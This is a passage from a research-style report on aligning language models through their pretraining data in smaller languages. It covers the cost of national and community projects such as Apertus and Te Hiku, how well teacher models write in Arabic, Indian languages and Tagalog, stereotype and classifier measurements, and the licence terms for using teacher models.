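Governments outside Europe have more often built on foreign models. Singapore set aside S$70 million in 2023 for a programme that includes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers trained the first versions from scratch, then built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and have since made a version from Apertus. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says the team wanted to know exactly what data a model had learned from. This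 is also useful for alignment, because a developer who starts from Apertus can look up which languages had a toxicity filter, while Qwen's makers do not publish their corpus.

Chile's national AI centre coordinated Latam-GPT, which launched in February 2026 on a budget of about $550,000. The model was trained starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. Rewriting the Spanish text in *MrBERT*'s mix would cost $47,000 with the fast teacher, which the project could perhaps have afforded. With the slow teacher it would cost $1.4 million, about two and a half times the project's entire budget.

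| Project | Money or compute | Starting point | Work on the pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Over 6 million GPU-hours for the largest model's final run | From scratch | Removed opted-out sites and personal data; toxicity filter in nine languages |
| OpenEuroLLM (Prelude 9B) | €37.4 million and over 10 million GPU-hours for the whole project | From scratch | Combined existing datasets and machine-translated text |
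| TildeOpen | 2 million GPU-hours | From scratch | Balanced the languages |
| SEA-LION | Part of a S$70 million programme | Now Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Apertus | Added Southeast Asian text |
| Latam-GPT | About $550,000 | Llama 3.1 | Added Latin American text |

### University groups

A university group with one machine of eight H100s has about 70,000 GPU-hours a year. Repeating the larger experiment of Minder and colleagues, including the annotation and a single pretraining run, would occupy that machine for 100 days. Few doctoral students get a shared machine to themselves for that long. Yu and Xiong's whole run, including the teacher, would take about three days, and annotating 5 billion tokens of a small language would take 16 hours.

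Larger academic projects win computing time on public supercomputers. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on filtered data for the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* reports a further grant of 2 million GPU-hours on the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, which the team will use to add speech, images and video. Two per cent of that grant would be enough to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens. But researchers win such grants for a stated purpose, which so far has usually been to build a more capable model.

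The clearest case of rewriting for values in a language other than English also comes from academic researchers. Liang and colleagues altered Arabic text and continued training from a Llama model, so they didn't have to pay for pretraining. Swiss academics could save on hardware through a service that CSCS (2026) is launching, which lets them send text to models it hosts. A linguist there could try out a teacher model without renting or configuring a chip.

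### Community organisations and control of data

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, started without a large computer or much money. By 2020, more than 400 people from about 20 countries had taken part in its translation work, which covered over 30 languages. Its members mostly produce datasets and tests that others can use to train and compare models. This is probably the most useful thing a volunteer network can do for data-stage alignment, because computing for a small corpus is cheap and trustworthy test questions are rare.

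In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recogniser that transcribes Māori with about 92% accuracy.

Speech recognition has little to do with a model's values, but the effort suggests how much checking a community can do. If 2,500 people each read 20 rewritten pages, they would cover 50,000 pages, which is 1% of a 5-billion-token corpus and 50 times the sample needed for a rough error rate.

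Te Hiku also kept control of the recordings. It considers itself their guardian, not their owner, and its licence restricts others to uses that benefit Māori. Iceland's deal with OpenAI was nearly the opposite. If a community withholds its text, it keeps a say in how developers use it, but general models will go on handling the language badly, including any that the community might later want as a teacher. Publishing the text will probably lead to better teachers, but it also lets anyone annotate the text using a constitution that the language's speakers would reject.

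Apertus respects opt-outs, but only whoever runs a website can set them, and the team treats a site with no accessible instructions as usable. Neither a Romansh speaker who posts on somebody else's forum nor Romansh speakers as a group can opt out. A community that wants collective control has to hold the collection itself, as Te Hiku does, and pay for storage and for somebody to answer requests.

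### Shortages that money does not fix

Apertus shares the public supercomputer Alps with many other users, including climate and weather researchers. CSCS manually moved extra machines to Apertus to meet release deadlines. Ibrahim reports that the project uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing and that the allocation is open to dispute.

Jobs that use few GPU-hours can still cause problems at a shared computing centre. Tokenizing the Apertus corpus took only about 60 hours on one four-chip machine, but it slowed the shared storage for everybody else, and the team had to coordinate closely with the centre's staff. Checking websites' opt-outs over the centre's fast connection produced traffic that internet providers mistook for an attack. Annotation would also mean reading and rewriting a very large collection of files, so a team would have to negotiate for use of the shared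 storage as well as chips.

OpenEuroLLM has a large grant, but in its *First year progress and next steps* (2026), project leader Jan Hajič names securing more compute for the final models as the main remaining difficulty. An alignment method that needs 3% of the grant would therefore leave less compute for a longer training run, whose benefits show up on every benchmark.

Engineers are scarce too. The Apertus report lists about a hundred people. Coles and colleagues describe months of faults that appeared only at scale. One was a Linux kernel error that kept crashing machines. The kernel's developers had fixed it in 2022, but the latest version that CSCS had validated still contained it. Another fault, in an Nvidia compiler, made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start. Staff from Nvidia and HPE, which supplied the hardware, co-wrote the paper.

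Most of these problems would not affect a small community. The faults became more likely as more chips worked on a single job, but rewriting can be split into separate jobs, with each copy of the teacher model handling its own share of the pages. One competent engineer with a rented machine can process 5 billion tokens. That engineer may still be hard to find, since they could earn far more elsewhere.

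The shortage of readers gets worse as a project takes on more languages. Checking 1,000 pages in each of Apertus's 1,811 languages would cost about $2.4 million at $1.30 a page, twice as much as annotating the corpus. For many of those languages, the team would struggle to find anyone to pay. Apertus's post-training data covers only 149 of the languages, or 8%.

Compute grants do not cover pay for reviewers, such as a Latvian editor. EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt* records an award of 500,000 node-hours to a European data project, for use within 12 months on a Spanish supercomputer. A state that wanted data-stage alignment in its own language would do better to add a modest cash grant for reviewers than to enlarge the compute allocation.

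Running the finished model costs money every month. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* reports that the organization set aside over 115,000 GPU-hours for September 2025, the month Apertus launched. Three and a half months at that level would have been enough GPU time to annotate all 15 trillion tokens. A community with a few thousand users would need far less, but hosting would probably still cost it more than the alignment did.

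### Pooling across countries

The largest shared effort so far is the translated corpus in 36 European languages that *MultiSynt/MT* describes. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) reports an allocation of 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo for the wider project, which combines OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM. If the team had used all of it on the corpus's 4.8 trillion tokens, each GPU-hour would have produced 1.6 million tokens, about the speed of the slow teacher. The allocation comes to about 83,000 GPU-hours per language, far more than most of the language communities could have won alone.

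*MultiSynt/MT* reports that models trained on the translated text matched the final score of models trained on HPLT 2.0, a collection of original web text, with about 72% fewer tokens, and eventually scored about 15% higher. The comparison favors the translated text a little, because a much larger version of HPLT now exists. It also measures ability, not values. The text was translated from Nemotron-CC, a set of English web pages that Nvidia selected, so 36 languages now share translations of what English speakers write about law, religion and family. A community that wants its model to reflect its own norms may find that this text works against that aim.

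Countries can also share work by building on one another's models. Ibrahim reports over four million downloads of Apertus, at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. If the Swiss team had annotated its corpus, everyone building on Apertus could have started from the resulting model at no extra cost.

Developers will share an aligned base model only if they want to use it. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5, from July 2026, narrowed the gap, but the Zurich agency Liip still had not used Apertus for clients because its answers did not stick closely enough to the documents it was given. Teo argues that some of the gap comes from Apertus's openness, since a fully open project has to do without some data. A small community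 may have to choose between a base model it can inspect and a more capable one whose corpus only the company that built it has seen.

### The dispute over national models

Schlag (2026), one of the leaders of Apertus, argues for building one's own model because a few people decide behind closed doors how commercial models behave. In Schlag's view, a public project can choose its own values and languages, keep data in-house and train the next generation of researchers. For example, Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton, is moving the translation of administrative documents to Apertus. This suits its migration office, whose files are personal and arrive in several languages.

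Ting thinks governments need AI so much that they should not depend on anyone "who can turn it off".

Meinhardt and colleagues accept the worry but doubt many of the products that companies sell in response. After reviewing the sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, they concluded that these often change how a country depends on American companies without ending that dependence. Nvidia had led or supported specialised data centres in 25 countries by June 2026. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of its code to switch, and the main alternatives are also American. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI suspended a large British infrastructure project on its own initiative. Meinhardt and colleagues also credit the companies with real benefits, such as giving local developers their first access to advanced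 chips.

The public projects also depend on foreign suppliers, though less visibly. Apertus was trained on Nvidia chips. Prelude closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and was trained partly on web pages selected by Nvidia. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) recommends deciding layer by layer what to build and what to get from partners.

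The economist Tera Allas thinks people exaggerate the danger of being cut off by suppliers. The main argument in Allas (2026), *AI and sovereignty*, is that buyers can nearly always switch to something similar, make the same thing another way, fall back on older technology or, at great expense, rebuild from scratch. The McKinsey Global Institute found that other supplier countries exist for three quarters of the trade that depends on a few suppliers. Sovereignty is then a kind of insurance, and how much to buy depends on how likely buyers are to lose a supplier and how much extra it would cost to switch.

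That extra cost is low for teacher models. Suppose a community rewrites 5 billion tokens with one teacher and later loses access to it or stops trusting it. If it has kept the original pages, it can rewrite them with another large, slow teacher for about $13,600 and continue training an 8-billion-parameter model for about $500 more. Testing the new teacher could easily cost more than both. If the old teacher was an open-weight model, the community could still run its own copy. The risk of losing a teacher is therefore a weak reason to spend $18 million on a training run.

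But Allas's argument is about supply, and much of Schlag's is about who chooses a model's values. A community will notice when a supplier fails and can replace it, but it may not notice when a teacher model changes the meaning of its texts. Switching teachers may not help either if all the capable ones learned from much the same web pages. Allas also concedes that domestic capability brings knowledge, skills and bargaining power even if the feared event never happens. For a small language, the most valuable capability may be a few dozen people who can spot errors in a teacher's output, and they cost far less than a supercomputer.

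## How well teacher models work in smaller languages

A teacher model can be good in one language and very poor in a related one. In *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), human raters scored texts by Google's Gemma 3 out of 5. Its Punjabi texts averaged 4.2, but its texts in Oriya, which has over 30 million speakers in eastern India, averaged 1.2. A community therefore has to test teachers in its own language, and published tests mostly cover languages with far more text than Latvian or Irish.

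### Arabic, an early direct test

Liang and colleagues first had GPT-4 rewrite 10,000 Arabic documents. Using GPT-4 for everything would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the before-and-after pairs. That model then rewrote 10 billion tokens of Arabic web text. They continued training two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in several languages, followed by the rewritten Arabic.

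The instructions to GPT-4 were mostly about tidying up grammar, advertisements, garbled characters, inconsistent style, formulas and computer code. Only one of the six criteria concerned values. It told GPT-4 to exclude anything illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts, so what counted as offensive to people in some twenty countries depended on an American model.

OpenAI's moderation tool gave lower toxicity scores to a sample of 8,000 documents after rewriting. The average score fell by 32% for sexual content, 27% for hate, 21% for harassment and 17% for violence. But the scores were already low before rewriting, so most of the documents probably contained little to remove. The highest average, for harassment, fell from 0.029 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

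On AraTrust, an Arabic test of truthfulness, ethics, privacy and safety, the larger model's score rose from 60.5 to 63.4 and the smaller one's from 55.0 to 55.9. On ACVA, which tests alignment with Arab culture and values, the larger model's score fell from 83.7 to 82.6 on a cleaned set of questions but rose from 80.3 to 81.4 on the full set. These figures don't isolate the effect of the rewriting, because the original Llama models used for comparison had received neither the rewritten text nor the 100 billion tokens of ordinary training.

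A smaller experiment does isolate it. The team trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on 12 billion tokens of unaltered text, another on the same amount of rewritten text, and a third on the unaltered text followed by the rewritten text. After identical training on 50,000 Arabic dialogues, each copy answered 700 provocative prompts. GPT-4 judged the copy trained on rewritten text more harmless and more helpful than the copy trained on unaltered text. The copy trained on both did best, although it had also seen more text. Liang and colleagues report a gain of 10.4% in harmlessness and 4.8% in helpfulness from their best version.

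The grading is the weak point, because GPT-4 wrote the examples that the Qwen model learned from and then judged the answers of models trained on the Qwen model's output. GPT-4 was also instructed to declare as few ties as possible, which turns small differences into wins. Arabic speakers had a minor part, with one researcher checking the translated prompts and the team reviewing 90 pairs of documents for invented facts.

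As the team added more rewritten text, helpfulness rose much faster than harmlessness. They suggest that Llama 3 was already fairly harmless, so it had little room to improve. Another possible explanation is that the instructions, which were mostly about tidying, mostly made the text tidier.

The job was also slow. The team used 2,048 chips for 48 hours to generate the 10 billion tokens. If every chip was busy, that is about 100,000 tokens per GPU-hour, less than a tenth of REWIRE's rate, even though REWIRE's teacher was 17 times as large. Another team could probably generate the same amount with far less compute.

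### Whether scarce text has to be rewritten

Liang and colleagues make a plausible case for repairing scarce text instead of discarding it, but their rewriting lost a larger share of the text than the toxicity filter for the Swiss model Apertus did. The rewriting turned 10 billion tokens into about 8.6 billion, a loss of 14%, while the filter removed 5% of the documents in each language it covered.

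The comparison is a bit unfair, since much of the missing 14% must have been advertisements, web links and junk. But rewriting a whole corpus to fix the worst 5% risks adding the teacher's mistakes to the other 95%. In a side experiment, GPT-4 rated the accuracy of several small rewriting models out of 10. Models trained on randomly chosen examples scored about 6.3, while one trained on heavily rewritten examples scored 5.1 and one trained on lightly rewritten examples scored 6.8.

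The argument therefore supports rewriting only the harmful pages, which is also much cheaper than rewriting every page. It is still unclear whether even that works better than filtering in Arabic, because these experiments compared rewritten text only with unaltered text.

Since 2024, research on alignment through pretraining data has developed mostly apart from research on generating training text in languages other than English. Maini, Tice, Minder and their colleagues worked on alignment in English, with better controls. Larger projects in other languages, such as *BhashaKritika*, have generated far more text than Liang and colleagues did, but mainly to make models knowledgeable and fluent. These projects are still good evidence on whether teacher models can write in those languages.

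### What predicts a good teacher

*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared ten teacher models in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. Each teacher produced about 10,500 prompts and answers per language, and the team repeated this three times. They then trained 240 student models, mainly copies of OLMo 3 7B, on this data. The data consists of post-training dialogues, so the study tests a teacher's command of a language but not how well it would rewrite web pages.

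Each teacher's score has two parts. One measures the text itself, using the variety of the prompts and answers, how predictable the answers are to the base model, and marks from a judge model. The other measures how much the student improved on tests of knowledge, mathematics and chat:

improvement = (student − base model) ÷ (reference model − base model)

The reference is an assistant that OLMo's developers made from the same base model. The team rescaled the combined score so that the average is 0.

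| Teacher | Parameters | Average of six languages | German | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 0.73 | 1.66 | 0.15 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 billion | 0.71 | 1.47 | −0.06 |
| Command A | 104 billion | 0.55 | 1.67 | −1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 0.47 | 1.64 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | 0.46 | 1.77 | −1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.14 | 1.20 | −0.96 |
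| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | −0.36 | 0.89 | −1.69 |

GPT-4o mini ranked first of the ten teachers in German but eighth in Arabic, so a teacher's performance in a large European language is a poor predictor of how well it will do in other languages.

Miranda and colleagues found that neither a teacher's size nor its benchmark results significantly predicted its score. With only nine models of known size, though, a real effect of size could easily fail to show up as significant. Within each family, larger models did better on average, including across all three sizes of Gemma and both sizes of Llama. Which company trained the teacher, and on what data, apparently matters more than size, but size still helps, so the finding that small teachers suffice for English may not extend to other languages.

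Properties of the generated text were a better guide to students' results. Together, the variety and length of the prompts and the fluency and variety of the answers predicted about 66% of the variation in results on held-back cases. This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the team ran every combination of teacher and language three times, so most held-back cases would have had near-duplicates among the cases used to fit the prediction. Still, a community could rule out bad teachers by examining a sample of their text before paying to train a student model.

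When nothing else is known about the candidates, Miranda and colleagues suggest choosing a teacher from the same family as the student. For three of the four base models they tried, the matching teacher ranked first or second. The exception was Llama, whose models were weak teachers for every student model.

### The link with a language's share of the web

Teachers did better in languages with more web text. German makes up about 6% of Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, and Arabic makes up 0.65%. Across the six languages, Miranda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.886 between a language's share of the archive and its teachers' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

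Six languages are very few for such a claim. The figure of 0.886 matches a ranking by each language's median score. If the languages are ranked by mean score, also calculated from the published results, Indonesian overtakes Japanese and the correlation drops to about 0.71, which could plausibly be chance with so few languages. The direction of the trend is still believable, since a teacher model needs training data in a language to learn it. But none of the six is a small language, so applying the trend to Latvian, which made up 0.08% of the *MrBERT* mix, means extrapolating well beyond the data.

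The student model could also explain part of the pattern. In Arabic, the improvement measure was negative for nine of the ten teachers. A negative value normally means that training made the student worse, but the formula divides by the gap between the base model and the reference model. If OLMo's own developers gained little in Arabic, that gap is close to zero, and the result can be a large positive or negative number.

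Miranda and colleagues then tried their advice on Tagalog, which they had kept out of the main study. A small Gemma model trained on 10,000 examples from Gemma 3 27B scored 49.5 on a Filipino benchmark. With examples from GPT-4o mini it scored 47.7, and with existing public examples 47.2. The differences are modest, but a native speaker, one of the researchers, found much bigger ones in the text. Without knowing which teacher had written what, the speaker marked 50 examples from each out of 5:

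| Teacher | Fluency | Cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Aya Expanse was nearly the best teacher in the main study, but its Tagalog read worse than GPT-4o mini's. One person noticed this while reading 150 examples. The average across six languages would not have shown it.

### Writing in the language or translating from English

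A developer can ask a teacher model to write directly in the community's language, or ask it to write in English and then have the text translated. Manoj and colleagues at the Indian AI company Krutrim used both methods to build a corpus of about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. That is more than twice the size of Sangraha, an existing collection of 251 billion tokens in 22 Indian languages.

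Teacher models wrote about 70% of the corpus from English web pages. Each prompt contained a page and an instruction to write a textbook chapter, a story or a how-to guide on its subject in a language such as Marathi. For the rest, the teachers worked from pages in Indian languages, descriptions of imaginary people such as a street vendor in Varanasi, solved mathematics problems, or search results on neglected Indian topics. The team also translated Cosmopedia.

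Before choosing teachers, the team had raters score texts from six models on grammar, faithfulness to the instructions, overall quality, accuracy and length. The raters didn't know which model had written each text. The table gives averages over the five criteria for seven of the ten languages.

| Language | Gemma 3, writing directly | Best model, writing directly | Best model, through English |
|---|---|---|---|
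| Punjabi | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Hindi | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Tamil | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Telugu | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Bengali | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Kannada | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Oriya | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Writing directly scored higher than translation in six of the ten languages, and translation scored higher in four. Most of these gaps mean little, because nearly all the individual scores fall on exact tenths, which suggests that only about ten texts were scored per model and language. The differences between models are much larger. A developer who chose Gemma 3 for its success in other languages would have produced unusable Oriya, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 both averaged 3.4 in that language.

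On grammar and readability alone, five of the six models scored lower when they wrote in English and translated than when they wrote directly in the target language. Gemma 3 averaged 2.4 with translation and 3.0 without it. The lower scores reflect the stiffness common in translated text, which a student model would learn along with the content.

Miranda and colleagues compared similar methods for dialogues and found that none was consistently best. In Arabic, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.80 when it answered existing Arabic prompts, 0.28 when it translated English prompts and answered those, and 0.03 when it wrote both the prompts and the answers. Aya Expanse did best with translated prompts and very badly with the existing Arabic ones. Bad translation also harms the steps that follow it. When a small translation model translated the prompts and Gemma wrote the answers, the score was no better than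 when the small model translated everything.

The Krutrim team also found that teachers generally produced fewer texts that failed the quality checks when the source page was in the target language. Instructions, however, worked better in English than in translation for most languages. In Gujarati, 16% of the texts failed with English instructions and 24% with Gujarati ones. A community that writes its constitution in its own language may therefore find that the teacher handles an English translation more reliably, and would then need to check that translation very carefully.

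Gemma 3 took 283 GPU-hours to generate a billion tokens for this project. At that rate, rewriting 5 billion tokens would cost about $4,200, near the top of the range estimated earlier for a teacher of its size.

It is less clear whether the synthetic text teaches a student model much. The team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text, then continued training it either with three more passes over the same text or with the synthetic corpus. Both resulting models scored about what guessing would give on all six tests, including 33.0% and 33.9% on a test with three possible answers. These scores give little support to the team's conclusion that synthetic text can stand in for scarce web text. In a better experiment, which started from a finished Llama model, the synthetic text gave slightly higher scores on two Indian-language tests, nearly equal scores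 on two and clearly lower scores on two, including 73.6% against 78.2% for recognising paraphrases.

### Lost cultural references and a partial remedy

Even a perfect translation keeps the original's subject matter. In the invented story, an AI system helps a farmer write a letter to a council, which then fines a dog's owner. Where village elders settle such matters and nobody writes to a council, the translated story would be grammatical but of little use as an example.

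Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, tried to repair translated prompts before a teacher model answered them. They translated 10,000 English prompts into each of 12 European languages, including Latvian, Basque and Welsh. They then used Gemma 3 27B to make the phrasing more natural and, in further versions, to replace foreign references with local ones or make the task harder. In their German example, a question about Thanksgiving first becomes one about Erntedankfest, the German harvest festival, and the answer changes from American dishes to German ones. The cultural version then replaces the festival with Christmas, which matters more in Germany.

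Fixing the phrasing alone barely helped on knowledge tests. The student's accuracy on Global-MMLU, for example, rose from 52.5% to 53.1%. Replacing the cultural references as well raised it to 57.9%. The gain was about 7 points on questions that depend on culture and 2 points on the others. But in creative writing, better phrasing alone was enough for GPT-4.1 to prefer the student's answers 64% of the time.

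The results were less consistent in the smallest languages tested. In Basque and Welsh, making the phrasing natural lowered mathematics scores compared with leaving the translation unchanged, though the other changes helped. Human judges compared the models in only two languages, both with plenty of text. Mora and colleagues did not test very small languages, and they think the method cannot work in a language that existing models don't handle at all.

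In data-stage alignment, the same idea would mean adapting a specification or a set of English stories before the teacher translates or expands them. This takes little work, since a person could adapt a few hundred situations by hand. Leaving the adaptation to the teacher is riskier. The teacher will replace Thanksgiving with Christmas because most Germans celebrate Christmas, and it could leave out a minority within a small language community in the same way.

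### Stereotypes before and after

Manoj and colleagues measured stereotypes in Hindi web pages and in the textbook-style text that teachers generated from them. Their test uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated from the words that appear near each word. Words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. For each word w, the test calculates

s(w) = average similarity of w to list A − average similarity of w to list B

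For religion, one group of words relates to Islam and the other to Hinduism, and the two lists contain negative and positive words. The effect size is the gap between the groups' scores, measured in standard deviations. Zero means no difference, and the team treats anything above about 1 as a strong stereotype.

| Stereotype | Source pages | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Islam with negative words, Hinduism with positive ones | 1.43 | 1.14 |
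| Lower castes with unpleasant words | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| Dark skin with negative words | 1.46 | 1.29 |

Religious, skin-colour and caste bias all fell, although the published prompts for generating text don't ask for less stereotyped writing. But the size of the reduction is uncertain. In two other samples of Hindi textbook-style text, the team measured religious bias at 1.30 and 1.34, and in one of those samples skin-colour bias was 1.46, the same as in the source pages. Only the reduction in caste bias looks reliable, since a second measurement put caste bias at 0.73.

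The format the developer asks for seems to affect bias more than the rewriting does. Religious bias was 0.67 in texts written from the viewpoint of imaginary people and 1.73 in how-to guides. In stories, the association of careers with men reached 1.58. A developer could check a few formats and drop the most biased at almost no cost.

The team also tried to correct the bias directly. For each religious term, they replaced about 20 stereotyped passages with ones that reversed the association, linking Islam with positive words and Hinduism with negative ones. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29. Few communities would want this correction, since it offsets insults to one group with insults to another. A more natural test would be to instruct the teacher, in its constitution, to describe both groups fairly.

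The measurements cover word associations in the corpus. They don't show whether a student model trained on it would repeat those associations, or whether students pick up a teacher's political or moral leanings.

### How far to trust a classifier outside English

Filtering requires a model to understand the language well, but not to generate text in it. Even in English, the classifier that Minder and colleagues borrowed put many harmless pages in its worst category.

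Manoj and colleagues used labels from a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to train a classifier that rates Indian-language text as high or low quality. They report that it is 98.9% accurate. It does not check for harm, but the way they tested it shows how an overall accuracy figure can mislead. Most of the 160,000 test examples were in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Tamil. All the examples in Kannada, Malayalam, Punjabi and Telugu were low quality, so a classifier that always answered "low" would have scored 100% in those languages. The test included no examples in Oriya.

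The team's classifier marked 45% of the generated Malayalam and 25% of the generated Telugu as low quality, compared with under 1% of the Hindi. The Malayalam may really have been that bad, since 70% of it also broke the length limits. But the test does not measure how much good Malayalam the classifier would reject.

Simpler filters also had trouble. A fluency filter flagged 15% of the Tamil text, partly because of the English names in it. A list of sexual terms flagged 5.3% of the Punjabi text and 0.2% of the Malayalam. Manoj and colleagues note that their word lists are incomplete and that some terms are offensive only in certain contexts.

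Liang and colleagues measured toxicity in Arabic with OpenAI's moderation tool. If the tool misses insults in dialect or wrongly flags religious vocabulary, those errors affect the reductions in toxicity they report. *MultiSynt/MT* would allow scores from the English originals to be reused, but Mora and colleagues list changes in toxicity among the known side effects of translation, so a harmless English page may not be harmless once translated.

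A useful test would report false alarms and missed harmful pages separately for each language. If speakers labelled 300 harmful and 300 harmless pages, each rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The labels would cost $780 at $1.30 a page, and finding 300 harmful pages in a small corpus would take additional time.

### Whether values learned in English carry over

For the smallest languages, whether values carry over from one language to another matters more than the quality of any teacher. A Shipibo-Konibo model, for example, would learn mostly from Spanish and English. If values carry over, speakers of Shipibo-Konibo could build on a corpus someone else had aligned and leave their own few pages unchanged. Otherwise, changing the English text would do little for conversations in Shipibo-Konibo.

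The main data-stage experiments can't settle it, because none of them changed the text in one language and tested the model in another.

The Arabic study hints that some good behaviour may carry over from English. Before any rewriting, Llama 3 8B, which had learned mostly from English, gave more harmless and more helpful answers in Arabic than Jais and AceGPT, two families of models built for Arabic. Llama 3 may also just have been more capable. GPT-4 was again the judge.

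Mora and colleagues found that local references helped their student models more on questions that depend on culture than on other questions, so what a model learns from translated English seems less useful where cultures differ. Their tests measured knowledge, but if values behave the same way, a refusal to explain how to poison a dog might carry over from English more easily than a sense of what neighbours owe each other.

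Testing this need not be expensive. A team could take two 3-billion-parameter base models that differ only in whether their English corpus contained reflections, and continue training both on the same 5 billion tokens of unaltered Latvian. By the earlier formula, this would take about 63 GPU-hours, or $190, per model. After giving both models the same post-training, the team could test them on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas in Latvian. It would also need to test them in English, because the extra training might have weakened the values in both languages.

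## Whose teacher models are used, and on what terms

Nearly every teacher model in the published pipelines is American or Chinese, including those used by European, Arab and Japanese teams. The largest American companies forbid customers to use their closed models to train competing ones, while several open-weight licences allow it. A community can avoid most of the legal trouble by choosing its teacher model carefully, but it will still depend on foreign developers to make the next one.

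### An inventory of the pipelines

A pipeline usually contains several foreign models, and some are easy to overlook. Minder and colleagues, whose project was led from Switzerland, used two Chinese models and an American one. They also depended indirectly on OpenAI, because the classifier they borrowed from Maini and colleagues was trained on labels from GPT-4.

The first examples for the French corpus SYNTH came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *It's All Training*, Gemini answered 81,264 requests and wrote 133 million tokens, about 0.17% of the finished corpus. Smaller models were trained on these examples and generated the rest, so Gemini influenced far more of the corpus than it wrote.

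*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team in Japan used Meta's Llama 3.3 to produce about 16 billion tokens of Python code and 2.3 billion tokens of mathematics. The team wanted to make a model more capable, not change its values, but Llama 3.3's licence would also apply if it were used to rewrite text for alignment.

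The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether the team could have used people or a model from its own country or language region.

| Project | Step | Model and maker | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues (Switzerland) | Finding harmful pages | Classifier trained on labels from GPT-4 (OpenAI, US) | Yes, people could label the examples |
| | Writing reflections | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (Alibaba, China) | Perhaps Apertus 70B, at a much higher cost |
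| | Judging reflections | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, China) | The team's own reviewers, for small samples |
| | Improving prompts | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, US) | Yes, the researchers themselves |
| Liang and colleagues (China and Saudi Arabia) | Writing 10,000 examples | GPT-4 (OpenAI, US) | Yes, Arabic-speaking editors |
| | Rewriting 10 billion tokens | Qwen1.5-4B (Alibaba, China) | Perhaps Jais (United Arab Emirates) |
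| | Starting point for the student | Llama 3 (Meta, US) | Jais, with less general knowledge |
| | Judging the student's answers | GPT-4 (OpenAI, US) | Yes, Arabic speakers |
| *It's All Training* (France) | Writing the first examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, US) | Probably a model from Mistral (France) |
| | Generating the corpus | Gemma 3 12B (Google, US) and Qwen3 8B (Alibaba, China) | Probably a model from Mistral |
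| Fujii and colleagues (Japan) | Rewriting code and mathematics | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, US) | Untested |

People can replace a teacher model when a few thousand examples are enough. Liang and colleagues note that their "alignment expert" could have been a person instead of GPT-4. If editors charged $13 a page, ten times the price assumed earlier for checking a page, 10,000 one-page examples would cost $130,000. A state could pay that, but most volunteer networks could not.

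Replacing the model that writes most of the text is harder. Minder and colleagues name eight of the roughly ten candidates they considered, and all eight are American or Chinese. Switzerland's Apertus 70B uses all of its parameters for every token, more than twenty times as many as the Qwen model they chose uses, so it would have run much more slowly. The smaller Apertus is about the size of a Qwen model they rejected for poor quality.

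The French team had a better alternative at home, at least for English. Mistral's Mixtral had already written Cosmopedia, the collection of synthetic textbooks.

The Arabic project could also have used a regional model, Jais, as a teacher. Liang and colleagues report that Jais scored 44.5 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.5 for GPT-4. On the full test of Arab culture and values, the two scored almost the same, at 79.5 and 79.4. A community with a similar choice might use the foreign model to tidy text and the local one to help judge what is offensive. But the team did not try Jais as a teacher, and answering test questions about a culture is easier than rewriting a page without offending anybody.

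Qwen was arguably the local choice for a team partly based in Shenzhen. Even the Arabic source text came from a Chinese institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A pipeline can therefore be local to the engineers who build it but still foreign to speakers of the language it processes.

### What the closed models' terms allow

OpenAI gives business customers ownership of what its models write, but forbids them from using it to develop AI models that compete with its own products. A community could therefore own its rewritten corpus and still break the contract by training on it. These terms come from the May 2025 agreement, and OpenAI's older *Business Terms* contain nearly the same rule. A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. A project should check the current text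 before it starts.

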